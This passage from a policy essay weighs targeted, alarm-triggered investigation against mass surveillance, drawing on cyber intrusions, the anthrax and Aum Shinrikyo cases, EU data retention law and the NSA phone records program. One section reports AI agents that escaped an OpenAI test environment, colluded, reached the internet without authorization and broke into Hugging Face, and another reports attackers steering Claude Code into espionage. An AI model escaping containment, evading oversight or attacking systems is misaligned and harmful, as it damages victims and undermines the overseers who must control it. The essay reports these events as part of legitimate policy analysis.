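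At the other extreme, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 in which attackers had manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, into trying to break into about thirty companies and government agencies. The tool did 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), and Anthropic attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. LexisNexis (2025) reports that over ten days Anthropic investigated the operation, banned the accounts it identified, notified the victims and worked with the authorities.

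Ten days is fast, but Anthropic had large advantages. It already held the attackers' accounts and a record of their requests to Claude, and it has a team dedicated to investigating misuse (Anthropic, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). Its task was also easier because it named a type of group rather than a person, and nobody had to prove the claim in court. Even so, the attackers had succeeded against a small number of targets.

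### Three cases against the clock

In the first case, a network intrusion, investigators have 29 minutes, the average reported by CrowdStrike. If the alarm goes off immediately, analysts confirm it in ten minutes and a judge signs a warrant in fifteen, investigators have four minutes left to find out who is responsible and stop them. Anthropic needed ten days, about 500 times as long as the whole 29 minutes.

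However, an intruder who moves to a second machine hasn't yet done serious harm. Extortionists usually need more time to find and encrypt important data, and spies may want to stay for months. The difficulty with patient intruders is detecting them. The median spy in Mandiant's data goes unnoticed for 122 days, which would leave ample time for a ten-day inquiry if the alarm came early.

The second case is a released pathogen. The anthrax letters were postmarked on two dates in 2001, September 18 and October 9. Doctors confirmed the first illness on October 4, which left five days to prevent the second mailing, to the senators. The Justice Department publicly named Ivins on August 6, 2008, almost 2,500 days later, so this investigation also took about 500 times as long as the time available. An air filter might have detected the spores sooner, since a BioWatch result takes at most a day and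 a half, but two more weeks would still have been far too little for an investigation that took almost seven years.

Investigators have their best chance when an attack takes months to prepare, and in one such case they came very close to succeeding. In June 1994, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people. Police at first suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, a resident who had reported the attack and whose wife was among the victims, because he kept chemicals at home. In November, government chemists found sarin residues in soil collected near the cult's compound at the foot of Mount Fuji. The residues were an environmental alarm, and they pointed to a site that belonged to a single organization.

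Police then had about four months before cult members released sarin on the Tokyo subway on March 20, 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. By then, detection, confirmation and much of the attribution were complete, but authorization and intervention were not. Japan had no law against making sarin, and police were wary of moving against a registered religious organization. A kidnapping gave them legal grounds for a large raid, which they planned for March 22. The cult's leaders learned of the raid and attacked first, partly to disrupt it.

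The Aum case supports the two-step design in that a sensor reading pointed to the right people months before the attack, without surveillance of the Japanese public. It also counts against the design, because the police were two days too late and their own preparations helped determine when Aum attacked.

AI could reduce that margin. If it let a similar group work six times as fast, four months would become twenty days. But much of the work is physical, and a chatbot cannot make a reaction vessel arrive sooner or a culture grow faster. AI would probably speed up planning and troubleshooting more than buying equipment and producing the agent, which are the steps most likely to leave traces.

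### Containing first and investigating afterwards

The main reply to the speed objection is that defenders can stop an attack without identifying the attacker. A security team can disconnect an infected machine from the network, cancel the stolen passwords and investigate afterward. This removes the delay for attribution and most of the delay for authorization, because a company doesn't need a judge's permission to disconnect its own computer. Kutscher recommends this approach. Because handovers between attack groups take seconds, Mandiant wants defenders to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent and clean up before a second group can act.

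Governments can also remove malicious software from many computers at once. In April 2021, the FBI obtained a warrant to enter hundreds of computers across the United States that ran Microsoft's e-mail server software and delete back doors that hackers had left on them. The owners were victims, and the judge did not have to find that any of them had done anything wrong.

Containment also falls on a machine or a building rather than a person, so a false alarm does less harm than a false accusation. But it isn't free. It is worthwhile when

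*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *L* is the loss that containment would prevent and *C* is its cost. If isolating a server for an hour costs $1,000 and an unchecked intrusion would cost $1 million, a company should isolate the server whenever the chance of a real intrusion exceeds 0.1 percent. If closing an airport costs $50 million and would prevent a loss of $5 billion, the chance must exceed 1 percent. In the earlier example of a network of air filters, one positive test meant a 0.2 percent chance of an attack and two independent tests meant 16 percent. With these invented costs, officials should wait for the second test before closing the airport, while a network administrator could act on the first.

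Containment can also come too late. On October 15, 2001, an aide to Senator Tom Daschle opened one of the anthrax letters. The Brentwood mail center in Washington, which had sorted it, stayed open until October 21 because officials believed that spores could not escape from a sealed envelope in dangerous numbers. Two of its workers died. To close the center sooner, officials needed to know where the letter had been and how anthrax behaves, but not who had sent it.

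The approach has a firmer limit when the first release cannot be reversed. A security team can restore an encrypted server from a backup, if the attackers have not destroyed it too, but cannot recall copied data. Once people carry a contagious pathogen away, containment means controlling an epidemic, with the problems of late and incomplete contact tracing. In these cases, the alarm has to go off during preparation, and investigators have to complete every step, including attribution, because before the release there may be nothing to contain except the people preparing it.

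Investigating afterwards also requires that some evidence survive. Wiping a machine to remove an intruder may also erase the traces. Mandiant found intruders who had been inside networks for nearly 400 days, but many organizations keep logs for only 90, so nobody could tell how the attackers had got in. Kutscher advises keeping logs much longer. This helps to find intruders, but it also means keeping longer records of what every employee and customer did.

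### When the attacker is an AI agent

When an AI agent attacks a system, investigators can trace an account, a server or a payment. The company that runs the model can see which customer's key the agent used, the owner of the data center knows who rented the machine, and somebody paid for both. Tracing these records is legally easier than identifying a person in a crowd by their face, because under *Zurcher* a judge can approve a search of a company's records without suspecting the company.

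An investigation may still identify the wrong person or nobody. The NCSC reports that attackers use cheap open models, which can run without an account at any AI company, or buy access from illegal resellers. If they bought access, the account holder may be another victim. Investigators may also not know they are looking for an AI agent. Sophos warns that AI's part in an attack often leaves no sign in the logs. In one case, it could prove the use of AI only because the attacker had left the software on a device that Sophos could examine.

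An attack in July 2026 had no human attacker. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its network. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's and had escaped from an environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Most of the times in this table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| July 2026 | Event |
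|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents carry out most of the intrusion |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses it, without knowing which model was responsible |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data is affected |
| 19, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 19, 17:37 UTC | OpenAI's staff begin stopping the test runs |
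| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence connecting its agents to the intrusion |
| 23 | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work involving the main model's family |
| 29 | OpenAI finds one more version still running and shuts it down |

Attributing the intrusion took about nine days from its start and four from its disclosure. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI's investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account that the agents had used for storage.

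Each company held half of the evidence, and comparing a few credentials and addresses was enough to connect the halves without searching the records of uninvolved people. That is about as targeted as an investigation can be. The comparison resembles the overlap searches that Segal and colleagues designed, but without the encryption. It might have happened sooner if the companies had exchanged those details on July 17, when they were already in touch.

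Detection was much slower. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not notice for weeks that the agents had begun colluding. By Willison's timeline, agents first got unauthorized access to the internet on May 26, and OpenAI responded 39 days later, on July 4, after the agents' activity had caused an outage. Even this response did not end the problem. After the alert on July 19, staff took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, much longer than breakout times of 29 minutes.

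Attribution usually aims to find a person to arrest, which made little sense here. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, so there were human decisions for investigators to examine. But the main US computer crime law applies to people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorization, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended this. The remaining questions are mostly about negligence and who pays for the damage, which a court can settle slowly.

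An AI agent is in some ways easier to stop than a person, because its operator can switch it off without a trial. But an agent can also run in many copies. OpenAI needed ten days from the first alert to find the last version of the model family, even though it was searching its own computers and had strong incentives to hurry. If the same agents had been running an open model on rented machines in several countries, no single company could have shut them all down.

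### Whether AI speeds up investigators

The best evidence that investigation can keep pace comes from the same incident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) claims that the company's defenders matched the attackers' speed with the help of AI. AI tools that sift security alerts connected the signals that revealed the intrusion. AI agents then analyzed a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructing the timeline and listing the stolen credentials in hours. Hugging Face estimates that this would usually take days.

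That is one company's estimate of its own work, without a comparison group, but it is plausible because current models are fast and cheap at tasks like reading thousands of log entries. The low cost also creates a privacy risk, because the same tools can read everybody's records as easily as an intruder's.

The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator who submits real attack commands from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines, and recommends that other defenders have such a model ready before they need it. An attacker who uses an open model avoids this problem. AI companies could reduce these refusals for defenders by approving trusted investigators in advance.

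Fast analysis did not identify the source, which matters more for the two-step design. Hugging Face had reconstructed what the agents did but still could not tell who was behind them. The answer came from a message between two companies. If log analysis takes three days of a ten-day inquiry and AI reduces it to three hours, the inquiry still takes more than seven days. The rest of the time goes to steps that AI speeds up less, such as interviewing witnesses, growing a laboratory culture or waiting for a foreign company to answer.

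AI also gives investigators a kind of evidence they did not have in 2001, because an attacker who plans with a hosted chatbot leaves a written record. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some that involved biological misuse. The company says it shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate.

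For now, attackers probably gain more from AI than defenders do. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to favor attackers in the short term because autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) adds that defenders cannot use AI in the same way attackers can. One likely reason is that an attacker's agent can fail many times with little consequence, whereas a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network does real damage. An investigator's mistakes do even more harm. If an AI system had named Steven Hatfill, who was wrongly suspected of the 2001 anthrax attacks, within an hour, it would still have implicated an innocent man.

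## How targeted investigation can widen into general monitoring

Most measures that would speed up an investigation would also broaden it. Governments have tried four of them: having companies store everyone's records in advance, letting investigators follow another contact without going back to a judge, letting them use data that another agency collected, and having software do the monitoring.

### Records from before the alarm

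After an alarm, investigators ask about the past, such as who was near the monitor on Saturday or who logged in to the server in March. They can find out only if someone recorded this before anyone knew the place or the server would matter.

The office of the US Director of National Intelligence asked the National Academies whether software could let agencies collect data only about their targets. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015) concluded that no software technique can fully replace bulk collection when analysts need information about the past after discovering a new target. The report defined collection as bulk if a significant portion of the data has nothing to do with current targets.

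The committee found partial substitutes. An agency may already hold useful data from earlier targeted collection, or a phone company may have kept records long enough. If the same people are going to act again, the agency can quickly add them to its targets and collect their future calls in place of past ones. That doesn't help if the event was unique or waiting is too dangerous, and both could easily be true of a single pathogen release. The committee took no position on whether the extra information is worth the loss of privacy.

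It also suggested controlling how agencies use stored data. The data would sit behind a barrier, and a program called a guard would accept only the types of search the rules allow and log every search. Outsiders could inspect the guard's software without seeing any secret data. Unlike the encrypted searches Segal and colleagues designed, this leaves the government holding everyone's records, so a later government could rewrite the guard's rules.

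European judges have focused more on what data companies may keep. In 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down a directive that required phone and internet companies to store everyone's traffic data for six months to two years. The court has since allowed some narrower retention requirements.

| Arrangement | What companies keep | When EU law allows it |
|---|---|---|
| General retention | Everyone's traffic and location data | During a serious threat to national security, for a limited but renewable period |
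| Targeted retention | Data on certain groups of people, or on places such as airports | To fight serious crime |
| Quick freeze | Whatever data still exist when the authorities order a company to preserve them | To investigate serious crime |
| IP address retention | Which customer had which internet address | To fight serious crime, and since 2024 lesser offenses under strict conditions |

A quick freeze suits the two-step design best because the alarm can trigger it. The alarm could also trigger the 90-day preservation requests in US law. In 2022, the court said that authorities may freeze data about people who are not suspects, including people who were in the area of a crime.

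But a freeze saves only what companies have not yet deleted. If phone companies delete location data after seven days and a filter result arrives a day and a half after a release, an immediate freeze would save records going back only five and a half days before the release. Those records might show a rehearsal, but they would not cover the months in which the attacker bought equipment. Washington's health officials learned of the 2005 tularemia result six days after sampling began. Under the same seven-day limit, a freeze at that point would have saved records from only one day before the sampling.

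Targeted data retention can also become general if lawmakers define the target so broadly that it includes almost everyone. A 2022 Belgian law covers whole judicial districts if they have at least three serious crimes a year per 1,000 residents. Critics objected that this could cover most or all of the country. The exception for national security can become routine too. In 2021, the French government ordered companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for a year, and it has repeatedly renewed the order.

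The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) summarizes Advocate General Maciej Szpunar's September 3 opinion on Belgian rules that let companies keep such data to combat fraud and attacks on their networks. He considered several of the rules unlawful, partly because companies could decide which data they needed and extend the retention period. However, he proposed allowing general retention if technical barriers kept different categories of data apart, so that nobody could combine them into a picture of a person's life. That would bring European law closer to the American committee's idea of controlling use, but it might not help investigators much after an alarm, since a large part of their work is combining records. The opinion does not bind the court, which has not yet ruled.

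Germany is considering the narrowest kind of general retention. A bill introduced in June would make internet providers keep records for three months of which customer had which IP address (Nicolas, *Bundesregierung*, 2026). *Sicherheit versus Freiheit* (Kurmann, 2026) calls it the country's third attempt at data retention and reports that experts doubt it would work. Experts at a parliamentary hearing on October 7 disagreed sharply (Bundestag, *Sachverständige uneins bei geplanter IP-Adressspeicherung*, 2026). The bill was still before parliament on November 16, when Germany's small Pirate Party issued a press release urging lawmakers to reject it and use quick freeze instead (Piratenpartei, *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht*, 2026).

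After a network intrusion, investigators could use IP address records to match an address in a server's log to a customer's name. The same records would be almost useless after an alarm from an air filter, because they don't show who was near the filter. Some evidence also suggests that police can manage without data retention. After Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the country's first retention law in 2010, researchers at a Max Planck Institute found no sign that police were solving fewer crimes. But crime statistics are weak evidence about something as rare as a biological attack.

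### From 300 seeds to millions of phone numbers

The National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of most Americans' phone calls for more than a decade. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The program began in late 2001 on the president's authority and continued from 2006 under secret court orders based on Section 215 of the Patriot Act. The public learned of it in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it.

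Officials could argue that the program was targeted, because analysts were not allowed to browse the records. Every search had to begin with a seed, usually a phone number. One of 22 NSA officials first had to find "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the seed was associated with a terrorist organization. That standard is close to what *Terry v. Ohio* requires for a police stop, but no judge checked the individual decisions.

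Analysts could then search up to three hops from the seed. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) says the NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012. Assuming 75 contacts per number, the board estimated that a year of such searches would produce records involving more than 120 million phone numbers, though overlap between suspects' networks probably made the true total lower.

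Analysts' freedom to use the results was more worrying than the number of hops. In 2012, the court approved a system that automatically copied all records within three hops of any approved seed into a second database, called the corporate store. Suspicion of a few hundred people therefore put the records of an enormous number of others into this database. Analysts could search it for anyone in it, without suspicion, as long as they had a valid foreign intelligence purpose. They could also combine the records with other data and keep them for longer than the usual five years. The court's orders did not require the NSA to log these searches.

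Even the check on seeds failed for years. In early 2009, the government told the court that the NSA had been comparing new call records daily with an alert list of almost 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which met the required standard. Judge Reggie Walton then required the agency to get the court's approval for each seed, except in emergencies, until it had fixed its procedures about six months later. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no evidence of bad faith and blamed such violations on the program's complexity and size.

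The board also asked whether the program had been useful. Intelligence agencies had offered twelve cases in which it had supposedly contributed to a success. The board sorted these by what the phone records had achieved, and some cases fell into more than one category.

| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no US connection | 5 |
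| Helped the FBI rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Identified an unknown suspect | 1 (arguably) |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Discovered a plot | 0 |
| Disrupted a plot | 0 |

The one unknown suspect had sent money to a foreign terrorist organization but was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him without the program. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

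The NSA discovered Najibullah Zazi's 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway by intercepting e-mails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan whom it was already monitoring. FBI agents then identified Zazi and followed him from Colorado to New York. Officials often cited the case to defend collecting a whole country's phone records, but those records added very little. They later supplied a number for one of Zazi's accomplices, whom the FBI already knew about.

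The White House rejected the board's conclusion that the program was illegal. In The Hill's *White House rejects privacy board findings*, press secretary Jay Carney said the president believed that the program, combined with other intelligence efforts, had made Americans safer and was "a useful tool." In the Washington Examiner's *White House rejects privacy panel’s call to end NSA phone spying*, a National Security Council spokeswoman said the president wanted changes to give Americans more confidence in the program. Two of the board's five members also opposed ending it.

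Supporters of the program reasonably argue that serious plots are rare, so a tool could fail to uncover one for seven years and still be valuable in the eighth. The board accepted that intelligence can be useful without supplying the decisive clue. But it thought a program affecting nearly every American needed stronger evidence, and the government had already had the chance to present its best cases.

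Police can also widen an investigation by recording people who don't meet the usual standard of suspicion. *Policing Uncertainty* (Stalcup, 2015) describes the suspicious activity reports that US police began sharing after September 11. A patrol officer reports something odd, such as a person photographing a landmark, and analysts share the report with other agencies if it seems "reasonably indicative" of planning for terrorism or other crime. This is a lower standard than reasonable suspicion, despite the similar wording.

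Police officers designed much of the system because police had stopped some of the September 11 hijackers for traffic violations before the attacks. One of them, Mohamed Atta, missed a court date, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. When police pulled him over again, they did not arrest him, apparently because nobody had flagged the warrant properly. In his case, police already had legal grounds for an arrest and needed a working warrant system more than extra reports.

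### Using the data for something else

In March 2020, Singapore launched TraceTogether, an app that used Bluetooth signals to record which phones had been near each other. The government promised to use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021, a minister told Parliament that police could also obtain the data for criminal investigations, under the ordinary code of criminal procedure. Police had already used this power in a murder investigation. By then almost 80 percent of residents were using the app or a small device that did the same job. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister who had given the earlier assurance, said he had not thought of the code when he gave it.

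In February, Parliament passed a law that let police access the data only to investigate seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and serious sexual offenses. Anyone who misused the data could be fined up to 20,000 Singapore dollars, imprisoned for up to two years, or both. The law narrowed police access, but it also kept an exception to the original promise, which had allowed none, for as long as the data existed.

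It would be hard to tell a murder victim's family that the government has useful evidence and refuses to look at it. But if investigators use data collected for public health, people may be less willing to cooperate with health officials in the next epidemic. After a biological attack, those officials might urgently need people to say where they had been.

In May 2020, weeks after launching its own app, Australia instead made any use of the data for ordinary police work a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. German law also barred police from using contact tracing data, but in late 2021 police and prosecutors in Mainz obtained details of 21 people from a check-in app called Luca. They were looking for witnesses after a man had a fatal fall outside a restaurant. The local health office helped them by treating the case as if it were an infection. Prosecutors later apologized.

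Avoiding a central database is the more reliable protection. Many countries' Covid contact-tracing apps used a system from Apple and Google that kept the list of contacts on each person's phone, so the police could not get everyone's contacts from a health ministry. Contact tracers learned less as a result, and investigators using a similar system after an alarm would too.

Governments can also authorize the reuse of personal data before they know what they will want it for. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) reports on a plan to give the European Union's police agency access to personal data related to "current and potential" cross-border investigations. Almost anyone could appear in a potential investigation, so "potential" would need a strict definition to limit whose data the agency could access.

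### When watching costs almost nothing

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's Jeep and followed it for 28 days. The Supreme Court held that this was a search. Justice Alito wrote in a separate opinion that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical," because police could rarely spare enough officers to follow someone for a month.

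In *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), the lawyer Kevin Bankston and the technologist Ashkan Soltani estimated how much those practical protections had been worth. They put the cost of covertly following a suspect with a team of cars at about $275 an hour. A GPS tracker costs about $10 an hour when used for one day, but only 36 cents an hour over 28 days. At those rates, watching one person for 28 days costs about $185,000 with cars and $240 with a tracker. A police department with a million dollars could follow five people for that long with cars, or about 4,000 with trackers.

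Bankston and Soltani propose a rule of thumb for judges. If a new technique costs a tenth as much as the old one, or less, it probably violates a reasonable expectation of privacy. They argue that high costs force police to choose the people they have most reason to suspect, so a court should require a warrant when cost no longer forces that choice.

The rule has merit, but cost is an imperfect measure of harm. Sampling sewers, for example, costs much less than questioning a whole neighborhood but intrudes less on residents. Also, if judges compared each technique only with the one before it, a series of techniques that each halved the cost would pass every time, even though four of them together would cut the cost by more than nine-tenths.

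Low costs matter so much because American law places few limits on the decision to start watching someone. Joh (2016) explains in *The New Surveillance Discretion* that police generally need neither probable cause nor reasonable suspicion to decide whom to observe, because observation alone is usually not a search. Judges seldom worried about this when police could observe only a few people. Joh accepts that police need some of this freedom, since they could never develop suspicion if they had to have it before they looked.

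Software changes how police use that freedom. It can scan social media posts or camera feeds for patterns and present officers with suspects, even if no crime has occurred and nobody was looking for a particular person. Joh calls for new ways to hold police accountable for these choices. Automated selection of suspects would remove the first step of a two-step design, since investigators would no longer wait for an alarm about a place or a computer system.

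A search that takes little effort can quickly become routine, as it has in Germany. Authorities there made 35.11 million automated requests in 2025 to find out who held a phone number or similar details, which is more than one a second and about twice as many as five years earlier. Members of the far-right AfD party cited these figures from the telecommunications regulator in a parliamentary question, which appears in the Bundesregierung's *Rekordwerte bei der Bestandsdatenauskunft* (2026). The government said it could not comment on the increase, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung äußert sich zu Bestandsdatenauskunft* (2026). Each request reveals little, and one investigation may involve many, but officers could not have made this many by calling phone companies.

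In *AI and Spying*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) expects monitoring to expand to the content of conversations. He compares two jobs for a private detective. A detective hired for surveillance reports where someone went, whom they talked to and what they bought, while one hired to spy plants a bug and reports what they said. Computers made mass surveillance cheap years ago, but someone still had to listen to the conversations and understand them. AI can now do that work, and Schneier concludes that "we are about to enter the era of mass spying."

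A rough calculation supports him. Suppose an agency has transcripts of everything a million people say and write, at 10,000 words each a day. A person reading 200 words a minute needs 50 minutes for each transcript, so the agency would need more than 100,000 full-time readers. If a small AI model costs 10 cents per million tokens (words or pieces of words), reading all the transcripts would cost about $1,300 a day. The model would make mistakes, but the agency could afford to have it read everything twice.

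After an alarm, a model could help investigators by searching the messages of a few legitimate suspects in minutes. But an agency that can use a model to read everyone's messages for $1,300 has little financial reason to wait for an alarm.

The possibility of general monitoring was part of a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in 2026. Anthropic was willing to let the military use Claude, but not for mass spying on Americans or for killing without human involvement, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*. The department insisted on using it for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the department labeled the company a supply chain risk, and a $200 million contract collapsed.

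The department said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the law allows more than people think. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Joh's account of police discretion supports him, since a promise to obey the law does little to limit surveillance where the law requires no suspicion. The department's best argument was that the government should decide, because voters can remove a government whose surveillance they dislike but can't remove the head of an AI company.

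Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label on Anthropic. In late August, a federal judge in California ruled that the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism during contract negotiations (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). On September 25, in a separate case, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., found "ample support" for the label and upheld it, with one judge dissenting. Anthropic was weighing its options (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). This litigation is unlikely to settle how far the government may use AI to watch Americans. A supplier's refusal is also a weak safeguard, since the Pentagon can turn to another company or run an open model.

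### How well the safeguards have worked

The most common proposal is to make investigators return to a judge each time they widen a search. Judge Walton's order in 2009 showed that this can work, at least for a few hundred seeds a year. Congress made the requirement permanent in 2015, when it ended the NSA's bulk collection. Under the new law, the phone companies kept the records, a judge had to approve each seed, and the NSA could go only two hops from it.

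Even so, in 2018 the agency received 434 million call records under orders that named 11 targets. That is more than 39 million records per target, including duplicates. The judges had approved the seeds without controlling how many people the hops would reach. A judge can limit that number only by ruling on each hop separately, with an estimate of its size.

A cap on the candidate set would help limit this widening. A judge might let agents look at up to 50 people and require them to explain why they need more before they continue. This would stop a search from spreading through a popular restaurant's phone number to everyone who has called it, and it would make agents begin with their best leads. The attacker might be the fifty-first person, so the cap has to be adjustable, and agents will ask for a high one. A judge could resist more easily if agents had to state in the application how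 many innocent people they expected to examine.

Public counts have probably done more to limit surveillance than their modest reputation suggests. The 434 million figure became public only because the law required the government to publish annual numbers. In 2018, the NSA announced that it was deleting three years of call records because phone companies had sent some that it had no right to receive. It shut the program down early the next year, and the legal authority for the program lapsed in 2020. The oversight board later reported that the revised program had cost about $100 million and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have. A program with those figures is difficult to defend, though the technical problems may have contributed more to its end.

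Wiretapping is the best American example of safeguards that lasted. Under a 1968 law, police need a judge's approval, may use a wiretap only to investigate listed crimes, and must stop after 30 days unless the judge extends the order. They must also try to avoid recording irrelevant conversations, and the people they targeted must normally be told afterwards. The federal courts publish annual figures on how many people police overheard, what share of the intercepted conversations were incriminating, and how many arrests and convictions followed.

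U.S. judges authorized about 4,100 wiretaps in 2015 and 2,400 in 2022, in a country of more than 300 million people. The decline partly reflects encryption and a shift to other evidence, such as stored messages and phone locations, so it does not prove police have become more restrained. Judges also refuse very few applications. But in more than fifty years, criminal wiretapping has not turned into routine listening to everyone, even though the equipment has become far cheaper.

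Deletion can work on a large scale too. In 2008, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain could not indefinitely keep the DNA profiles of people who had never been convicted. Parliament changed the law, and by 2013 the authorities had removed more than 1.7 million profiles of innocent people from the national database. Singapore said in 2023 that it had deleted its contact tracing data, except for data connected with the murder case. In both countries, officials had a legal duty to delete and the public was watching. No such check applied to the phone numbers the FBI collected in the High Country Bandits case.

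If an agency deletes everything immediately, a defendant may lose records that point to someone else, and an auditor can't examine the agency's searches. A better rule is to seal the file when the investigation closes, let only a court reopen it, and delete it once any trial and appeals are over. The log of who searched for what can be kept longer if it does not contain the data itself.

Limits on using data for other crimes are the hardest to maintain, as Mainz and Singapore showed. Courts can enforce these limits by refusing to admit the evidence, but that does little to stop an agency that does not plan to prosecute. Lawmakers will also face pressure to allow the data to be used for more crimes after every shocking case in which it could have helped.

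### Signs that suspicion no longer matters

A scheme can keep the words "reasonable suspicion" in its rules long after suspicion has stopped limiting anything. Several changes would reveal this:

- Investigators begin examining people when there has been no alarm, because software has selected them.
- Analysts can search the records of people near a suspect, or of people they have already cleared, without new evidence.
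- Officers cite old, unconfirmed alarms as grounds for suspecting whoever is nearby, as some did with gunshot alerts in Chicago.
- The government keeps renewing a temporary order to store everyone's data without pointing to a new threat.
- Most of the resulting arrests are for offenses unrelated to the danger that justified the scheme.
- The number of people examined grows much faster than the number who turn out to be involved.

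The last sign is the easiest to measure. Suppose that in its first year a scheme has 20 confirmed alarms, and investigators examine 200 people and find that 4 were involved. In its fifth year there are again 20 alarms, but investigators examine 8,000 people and find that 5 were involved. The share of examined people who were involved has fallen 32-fold, from one in 50 to one in 1,600, yet the agency could truthfully announce that it had caught more offenders than in its first year.

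To notice when targeted investigation is widening into general monitoring, outsiders need annual counts of alarms, confirmed alarms, people examined, people cleared and people charged. They cannot tell from Germany's total of 35 million requests how many people the requests concerned or how many requests led to anything, and OpenAI's count of police referrals has a similar gap.
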